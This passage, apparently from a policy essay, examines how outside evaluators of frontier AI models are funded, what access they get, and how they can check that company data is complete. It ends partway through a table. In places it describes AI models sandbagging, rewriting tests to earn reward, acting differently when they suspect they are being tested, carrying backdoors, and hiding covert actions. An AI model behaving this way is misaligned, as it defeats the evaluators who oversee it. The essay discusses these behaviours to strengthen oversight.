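METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations or its reviews of companies' risk assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic is also discussing a larger role for METR inside the company, and METR would fund that work itself.

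Wanting to keep that access can still make evaluators cautious. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk about watching what they say so that companies will invite them back. METR relies heavily on such access. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Every listed report on a leading American company's model relied on that company's cooperation.

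Transluce will also work without payment when it examines OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest.

It is odd for the company under evaluation to do this screening. OpenAI has good reason to keep out people with ties to a competitor, but little reason to object to ties to OpenAI itself, which are the ones that threaten the evaluation. It could also use the process to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce has promised to report any of its access requests that OpenAI refuses, and it could also report any people OpenAI rejects.

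Goodfire, another of the four organisations that OpenAI brought in, will use its own software to look inside OpenAI's models, monitor their training and help correct unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Goodfire may find problems that an evaluator with less access would miss. But if it also helps to fix them, it has an interest in reporting that the fixes worked, so it is a poor choice as the only judge of those models.

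Government institutes don't need a company's fees either, but they too depend on companies voluntarily giving them access. AI companies also contribute to the British institute's grant fund, the Alignment Project, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. A government could replace that money more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it may have its own reasons not to offend large AI companies, such as wanting their investment.

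### Donors with ties to AI companies

Many evaluators see donations as the way to stay independent. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy "to ensure our continued independence". Donations free an evaluator from having to win the company's next contract, but they protect its independence less when the donors' own wealth depends on the company.

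Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the clearest figures. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves, so Transluce could truthfully have said that it took no money from AI companies without mentioning the source of more than a third of its revenue. The policy requires Transluce to publish these shares every year. It also allows Transluce to do paid evaluations in future if it discloses them, though it had done none when it last updated the policy.

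METR is stricter, taking no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from access and free use of models, NPR reports. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address its ties to investors.

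Much of the philanthropic money may come from one funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article by itbb, traces 30 to 40% of all recorded funding for AI safety research to Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The percentage is unreliable because the article gives $336 million both as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

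Open Philanthropy's list of grants confirms that it pays for evaluation work, but does not show how large its share of the funding is. The list includes $4.1 million in general support in 2025 for Epoch AI, which tests AI abilities, and $680,000 for the researcher Daniel Kang's work on such tests. It also includes two grants totalling about $55,500 to SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's Astra model.

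Some funders also have close ties to Anthropic. itbb cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced any grant. It also names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. According to itbb, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on safety and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board.

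SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. It has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which counts against the idea that it is simply favouring its funder. An investor could still benefit from a ranking in which every company scores badly but his own ranks first. Comparing how an evaluator treats different companies would be the easiest way to find such bias, since a donor who owns Anthropic shares may gain from a harsh report on OpenAI as well as a favourable one on Anthropic.

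Relying on a few donors also makes evaluators financially vulnerable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has worked with METR to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. itbb reports from tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, because a charity can record a grant for several years as income in one. Still, an organisation with these finances would struggle if it lost its largest donor.

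The share of evaluators' funding linked to Anthropic may grow. According to itbb, the company's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. If some of that money reaches evaluators, more of them could, like Transluce, receive no income from Anthropic itself but a good deal from people whose wealth comes from it.

### Comparing the safeguards

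Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish a policy on conflicts of interest and to follow it. METR has recently adopted such a policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. Disclosure lets readers judge a report with the evaluator's incentives in mind, though it doesn't remove those incentives. Its value depends on the detail, since readers learn far more from Transluce's percentages than from a general statement that an evaluator has philanthropic support.

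A revenue limit would cap the share of income that an evaluator may take from any one company. In the model, this keeps V small relative to the evaluator's other income. The limit is hard to apply when there are so few clients. An evaluator funded only by equal fees from six AI companies would receive almost 17% of its income from each, so it would need other income to meet a 15% cap. The limit would also have to count donations from the companies' employees to cover an arrangement like Transluce's.

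Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators may later work for the companies they judged, and that people who come from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell. A cooling-off period addresses the first problem by requiring a wait between the two jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A rule that made evaluators wait a year before joining a company they had assessed would give them less reason to impress it. But it could do serious harm in a field with so few specialists, because some would rather give up evaluation than the chance of a job at an AI company.

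AI companies may also want waiting periods to protect confidential information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions their worry that evaluators could take such information to rivals. A rule that kept OpenAI's evaluators from moving to Anthropic would protect OpenAI's secrets, but it would not address the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hoped for a job at OpenAI. The effect of a waiting period therefore depends on which employers it covers.

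Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours a pool funded by companies and governments. She compares AI evaluation with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. A pool would not stop this shopping if each company could still use the money to hire whichever evaluator it liked. The company would no longer control the payment but would keep the power to reappoint the evaluator, which d measures.

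Sharing the cost of inspection has an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it presumably had a financial reason to find faults before they caused an explosion. A pool that only paid for AI evaluations would lack that incentive.

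Having a third party assign evaluators lowers d most directly, and the Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for it. None of the arrangements in the table does this. Anthropic comes closest, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers the company selects for its Risk Reports. An assigning body would hold a lot of power. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed evaluators inside companies but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Publishing the criteria and choosing at random among qualified evaluators would limit the assigning body's power.

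Of these safeguards, outside assignment combined with pooled payment would do the most to reduce the company's influence through the contract itself. It would still need some disclosure of donors and a ban on other significant business with the company. The ban is needed because pooled payment cannot remove eW. A revenue limit would add little once the company no longer controlled the contract.

### State laws and the White House accord

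Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled who funds the evaluators and how much access they receive.

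The looseness of the accord's commitments has already mattered, because OpenAI can choose to be judged by them instead of by a more demanding promise that Sam Altman made earlier. OpenAI presents its November agreements with four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The new terms fall short of that promise.

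California went further than a voluntary pledge in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on evaluators. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. A registry can help the public identify evaluators, but it does not by itself change who hires them. Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

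The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires independent assessment in certain situations, according to Koivula and Tlaie. In the US Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law, and Representative Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote on it.

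Supporters of legal requirements want to reduce the companies' bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong requirements can also prevent testing that companies carry out only to reassure the public.

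Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This is a good reason to write the requirement carefully, but a weak one for leaving evaluation voluntary. A company that would do only the minimum under a legal duty might do nothing without one, and cooperation matters less when the evaluator has a right to the evidence. However, a law that required an audit but let the company choose and pay the auditor would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

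## What internal data an evaluator needs and how to check that it is complete

An evaluator depends on the company for data, even if the company neither chose nor paid them. What data the evaluator needs, and how much, depends on the claim they are checking. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, that its filters stop such requests in practice, or that it never rewarded the model for cheating during training.

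| Claim | Tests on the model | Records | Documents and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Queries to a version that doesn't refuse; extra training to bring out hidden ability; earlier checkpoints | Transcripts of the company's own tests; the share of training data on the subject | Test methods; staff who know which prompts and tools worked best |
| A safeguard works in use | Attacks on the safeguard; the score it gives each request | A random sample of usage logs; settings that show where the safeguard ran; past incidents | Lists of exemptions; engineers who maintain the system |
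| Training did not reward bad behaviour | Comparisons between checkpoints | Samples of the model's attempts during training, with their scores; the scoring rules and any changes to them | Internal reports of problems; staff who ran the training |

Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because a failed test has several explanations. A model that gives no useful answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge, may have learnt to refuse, or may be deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. An evaluator who can only query the public product can't tell which explanation is right. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, rules out learnt refusal. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples the evaluator picks, can bring out knowledge that the model would otherwise not show. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model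 saved during training, can also help. If the score on a biology test drops sharply late in training, the model has more likely learnt to refuse or hide the answers than lost the knowledge.

An attack on the public product shows only how a safeguard performs when it is running. To find a gap like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, an evaluator needs access to the system's settings or to an engineer who knows about the exemption.

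The claim about training depends most on records. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt the model makes at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scorer checks only whether software passes its tests, the model can earn a high score by rewriting the tests. The finished model may still behave well whenever an evaluator is watching. To find out what training rewarded, the evaluator has to read a sample of the attempts with their scores, then ask the staff whether they changed the scoring rules during training and why.

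### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. It then proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
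|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several versions, including checkpoints and a helpful-only model; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; the probability of each possible next word; filter scores | The model's internal activations and gradients; direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; the company's statements about its own tests; how well safeguards perform | Detailed test methods and settings | Contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; rules on staff access |
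| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients measure how its output would change if those numbers, or the model's parameters, were slightly different.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three terms in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had to judge current practice from public documents. They think the leading companies could clearly reach the second level today.

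Many evaluators do not get even the first level. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, also far short of 20. A single label can hide such a shortfall, because a company might offer fine-tuning, which belongs to level 2, but leave no time to use it. An evaluation report is more informative if it lists model access, information and time separately.

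Limited access can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model gives the right answer to a dangerous question 3% of the time, an evaluator who asks it ten times has about a 74% chance of never seeing that answer. With access to the probability of each next word, the evaluator could estimate the 3% directly, at least when the answer is short. Some faults are even harder to find from outside. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, and nobody can try every possible input.

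A false positive makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may succeed once by luck, and an evaluator with only a few days may not be able to repeat the test. The evaluator may also not know which safeguards would block the same answer in the released product. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and information would also reduce false positives, which gives companies their own reason to provide both.

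### The case for looking inside the model

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose developer keeps its parameters secret. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argued that evaluators now need deeper access to test for deception. The reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is probably in a test and behave differently. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every test and misbehave after release.

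The most direct evidence comes from a project Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. In its written reasoning, o3 sometimes speculated that it was being tested. When the researchers deleted those passages, the rate of covert actions, meaning actions the model hid, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that o3's suspicion affected its behaviour. Ordinary tests still have some value, since they detected covert actions in more than one case in eight even when those passages were not deleted.

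The experiment required editing a model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't do, but not access to its activations. For evidence from activations, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview. Using probes, small classifiers that look for a particular concept in the activations, Anthropic found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model's reasoning mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. With a different tool, which turns activations into text, Anthropic found signs 16% of the time where the model's reasoning didn't mention it. These results suggest that written reasoning leaves a lot out, but how much is uncertain because there is no independent record of a model's evaluation awareness to check either tool against.

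Anthropic has also suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that certain kinds of bad behaviour became somewhat more common. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any such method a company uses on its own models, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this rule, but the rule is reasonable. The company has already built the tool and considered it worth using, and the evaluator can work through the company's servers without receiving a copy of the model.

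### What a sample of logs can prove

An evaluator needs usage logs, usually a sample of them, to find out how often a safeguard fails among real users. White-box access does not provide this information.

Suppose that an evaluator draws 3,000 sessions at random, reads them all and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean sessions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

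(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or one session in 1,000. For any random sample of n sessions with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n. If the service handles a million sessions a day, the result allows for up to 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the evaluator would need a sample of 300,000 sessions with no failures, and to lower it to one a day, three million.

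Nobody can read that many, so evaluators have to use an automated detector, often another AI model. If the detector catches only a share s of real failures, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(n × s)

With 3,000 sessions and a detector that catches half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 failures a day. If the evaluator doesn't know what share of failures the detector catches, a clean result provides no bound. The evaluator can estimate that share by hiding known failures among the sessions. If the detector catches 45 out of 50, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, which puts the bound at about 1,250 failures a day. The planted failures also need to resemble real ones, because a detector may catch a crude request for bomb instructions but miss the same request spread over 40 innocent-looking messages.

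The calculation also fails if the company picks the sample. Suppose 2% of the million sessions, or 20,000 a day, are long tasks in which the model works alone, and the safeguard fails in 5% of these and in no other sessions, producing 1,000 failures a day. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would include about 60 long tasks and probably some failures. If the company instead supplies 3,000 ordinary chats, the evaluator will find no failures. The long tasks may be missing because they are stored in a different database, even if the company isn't trying to hide anything.

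An evaluator who suspects that long tasks are riskier can sample more of them. If 1,500 long tasks show no failures, the bound on the failure rate for that group is 0.2%, or 40 failures a day. That leaves only 1,500 other sessions in the sample, so the bound for ordinary chats doubles to almost 2,000 failures a day. The best split depends on where failures would do the most harm. Even a perfect sample describes only past use, and an attacker may later find a new way around the safeguard.

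### Facebook's missing users

Social scientists ran into these problems when Facebook supplied them with data about itself. In 2018 the company began working with Social Science One, a research consortium founded by the academics Gary King and Nate Persily, to share data on the links that users saw and posted. More than a year and a half later, according to a statement carried by the Social Science Research Council, Facebook had still not released the full dataset it had promised, only a "light" version of very limited scientific value.

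The dataset eventually had about 10 trillion cells. It recorded views, clicks, shares and reactions for every link shared publicly by users at least 100 times since the start of 2017, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American data left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that researchers had been using the data for about two years by then. Fabio Giglietto, an outside academic, had spotted the flaw, according to *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric, 2021).

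In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the error by comparing the Facebook data with figures from Nielsen, a company that tracks the browsing of a representative panel. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the flawed data, but 7% in the corrected data. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse, which counts against the idea that the company was trying to make itself look good.

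The rule that a link needed 100 public shares to be included, which Facebook had disclosed, caused a larger distortion. In the Nielsen panel, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. When the researchers applied the 100-share rule to the panel's data, the figure rose to 7%, because people are more likely to publicly share a fake story they have seen than an ordinary link. Because researchers knew about the rule, they could correct for it, which they could not do for the missing users.

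The comparison had given a warning before Facebook admitted the error. In their original paper, the researchers applied the same rule to both datasets and found 10% in the Facebook data and 7% in the panel. They wondered whether differences such as phone and desktop use explained the gap. The figures matched after the correction.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next collaboration gave outsiders a much larger role. Before the 2020 US presidential election, its researchers teamed up with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. King and Persily recommended the two leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. The terms allowed the academics to publish whatever they found. Facebook, now Meta, paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

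The main experiments changed part of consenting users' feeds. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm, and others no longer saw reshared posts. Surveys then measured whether their political views changed. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary from Tucker's research centre at New York University, the algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but changing them did not sway political attitudes.

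The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but had "independence by permission", and that it should not be a model for future projects. He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

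The academics controlled the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. But they could not access the raw data on individual users, so they checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also declined to test any new feed designs the academics might have invented.

Wagner also described a problem that access rules alone would not solve, which is that outside researchers may not know what data they could ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible after all, and that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer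 what they knew. Wagner could not tell whether that had happened here or whether there had been a misunderstanding.

The order of the papers also has two possible explanations. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. But experiments are also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, and the first headlines were favourable to Facebook.

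A more serious problem became public in September 2024: the paper on the time-ordered feed experiment had not reported 63 emergency changes that Meta made to the feed while the experiment was running. Meta made the changes from around the start of November 2020 to reduce the spread of false claims about the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, by Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues, showed that the changes had reduced misinformation for the control group, which kept the usual algorithm. University College Dublin, Grabowicz's new employer, put the fall in views of misinformation at 24% or more and said that Meta returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

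A change in the control group can reverse the result of an experiment. In an invented example, the control group uses the algorithm and normally sees 100 misleading posts, while users given a time-ordered feed see 90, so the algorithm increases exposure to misleading posts. If emergency measures cut the control group's figure by 24%, to 76, the algorithm will appear to reduce exposure to them.

*Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism, acknowledging that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. In the original paper, the academics had cautioned that the results might have been different if they had replaced the usual algorithm with something other than a time-ordered feed. Because that caveat was about the replacement,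 readers could not have learned from it that the usual algorithm had itself changed during the study.

In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the project's academics, reject a related charge that the project let its industry partners control how it coded its variables. They agree, though, that companies have too much power over access to data. Before the dispute, Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics were unpaid, did not answer to the company and had full independence throughout. Those conditions would not have prevented the change in the control group.

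The finding on attitudes has held up better than the finding on misinformation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the project, reports an experiment that cut the content users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no effect on their attitudes. The emergency measures may have weakened this experiment too, by leaving less misinformation to remove.

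### Checking that the data are complete

The Facebook cases suggest that an evaluator should find out what data exist before asking for any. A request for "logs of blocked conversations" will not reveal a system that never logged anything. The evaluator can learn what to ask about from an inventory of the company's databases, models in use and internal tools, and from interviews, especially with engineers who are free to say what else to examine.

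To prevent the company from choosing the sample, the evaluator can ask it to finalise the list of all sessions in the period before any are selected. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry, and give it to the evaluator. The evaluator then selects sessions at random and requests them. If the company removed a bad session from the list after learning that it was selected, the fingerprint would no longer match.

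This doesn't help if sessions were missing from the list from the start. The evaluator can look for gaps by comparing the list with records that the company keeps for other purposes. If the billing system counted 31 million sessions in a month and the list has 29 million, somebody has to explain the difference. An outside source, like the Nielsen panel, is better because the same fault is less likely to affect both it and the list. Outside sources are scarce in AI, but customers' records or reports from users could cover part of the traffic.

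The evaluator also needs a dated record of changes to the system. In the election studies, such a record would have shown the 63 emergency measures. For an AI model, it would cover new checkpoints and changes to filter thresholds and standing instructions. A company that tightened its filters for the two weeks of an evaluation could supply complete and accurate logs and still mislead the evaluator about the rest of the year.

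A company can sign an attestation for facts that the evaluator cannot check. OpenAI, for instance, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation makes someone answerable for a false statement, but it can't be more accurate than the company's own knowledge. In 2020, Facebook would probably have attested in good faith, but wrongly, that its data covered all American users.

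### What access costs and how to limit the risk

Companies have real reasons to restrict access. An evaluator's account might be hacked, an evaluator might take ideas to a competitor, and a leaked list of ways around a filter would help attackers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

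Their access-risk matrix rates how far each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that the harm would be much harder to bring about without that access. The rows and columns most relevant to evaluators are these:

| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
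| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. They consider queries and evaluation results the least dangerous overall. Every kind carries some risk. Someone with only query access could train a copycat model on the answers, which OpenAI has said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done.

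The matrix supports caution about white-box access, but not refusing it altogether. It puts reading a model's activations in the same row as reading its weights, the parameters that make up the model. An evaluator who receives activations for a few thousand test prompts has much less than a thief who obtains the weights, and with them the whole model. The high rating for theft is reasonable for the weights but probably too severe for the activations that Apollo wants.

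The ratings are also expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and few real incidents support them. The incident most similar to an outside evaluation happened in February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and a full copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those researchers had the model itself, which an evaluator rarely needs.

Access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that a company must set up safeguards, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A longer evaluation can delay the release, or the model may change so much that the evaluator ends up testing an outdated version. They suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything each time.

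One remedy is to have evaluators work in a secure physical or virtual room, where they can run their analyses but cannot take away the model or raw records, and where their accounts expire automatically. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) described a version that would let evaluators run any analysis on a model's internals without being able to copy its parameters. They considered evaluation on company premises preferable but not yet feasible. OpenAI's late-2026 pilot with Transluce provides for the use of company devices and workspace.

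However, security measures can weaken independence. RUSI's list of controls includes screening the evaluators' staff, recording their sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries. A company that sees every query learns which tests the evaluator uses, and could train its next model to pass them. It would be safer if a security team kept the recordings and was barred from sharing them with the people who train models.

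Under staged access, an evaluator gets the most sensitive material only in the cases that need it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their first level of access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, and their second for a large jump in capability. An evaluator might also start with queries and move on to activations if the model seems to be sandbagging. The two sides should agree beforehand on what triggers deeper access. Otherwise the company will decide whether a worrying result justifies it after seeing the result.

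Privacy-preserving queries go further by hiding the raw data from the evaluator. The evaluator sends a question, such as how many sessions the filter flagged in March, and receives only the answer. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can work out whether a particular session is in the data. With a common form of noise and a fairly strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1), the answer to a counting question is typically off by about 14. An error of that size hardly matters when the true count is 30,000 but makes the answer useless when it is three. The method therefore suits questions about common events better than questions about rare failures.

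Other techniques rely on secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that process data without exposing it, or on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. They would not solve the completeness problem either, because a company could prove that it counted correctly without having counted every session.

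### A legal right to data

An article in Tech Policy Press on the emergency changes argued that science cannot depend on the whims of the companies it studies, and noted that Meta had not set up a similar project for the 2024 election. In the European Union, researchers no longer have to rely entirely on a company's permission, because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

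Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

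The research must concern risks to society in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. Research on these measures amounts to programme evaluation, since it could examine whether a platform's work against misinformation achieves anything. Under such a system, a regulator would have ruled on the request for network data that Meta turned down. The rules implementing Article 40, in force since October 2025, also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers depend less on staff volunteering what they know.

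The right covers only access to data, so researchers still need the platform's cooperation to change anyone's feed, as they needed it for the 2020 experiments. A regulator has no easy way to tell whether a platform has supplied everything, and could have forwarded Facebook's incomplete dataset without noticing that data was missing.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does not cover AI models as such. As a precedent for AI, Tlaie and Farrell cite the audits required elsewhere in the Act, in which platforms must open their source code and other relevant data to the auditor. But each platform hires and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. A university researcher who wants to see an AI company's training records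 or usage logs has no comparable right and still has to ask the company.

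## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

In an outside review, a company explains in writing why it thinks its models pose little risk, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence and reasoning support that conclusion. A reviewer who cannot see the company's training records or usage logs can still examine the argument based on them.

The company starts by breaking its conclusion into claims. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, for instance, Anthropic made eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and listed limitations. The reviewer receives the unredacted draft, often with supporting documents, and asks about anything that seems to be missing. The reviewer's main task is then to check whether each piece of evidence supports the claim it is cited for, and whether the conclusion would hold if one of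 the claims were false. Finally, the reviewer publishes where it agrees and disagrees.

In an independent assessment, the assessor chooses the question, runs its own tests and makes its own argument, using the company's report as one source among several. An assessor can find a risk that the company never considered, whereas a reviewer mostly finds weaknesses in what the company wrote. An assessment also requires more time and access than a review. In practice the two can overlap, because a reviewer may bring its own test results.

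METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public examples of the method. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026, and that spring METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
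|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field is very low |
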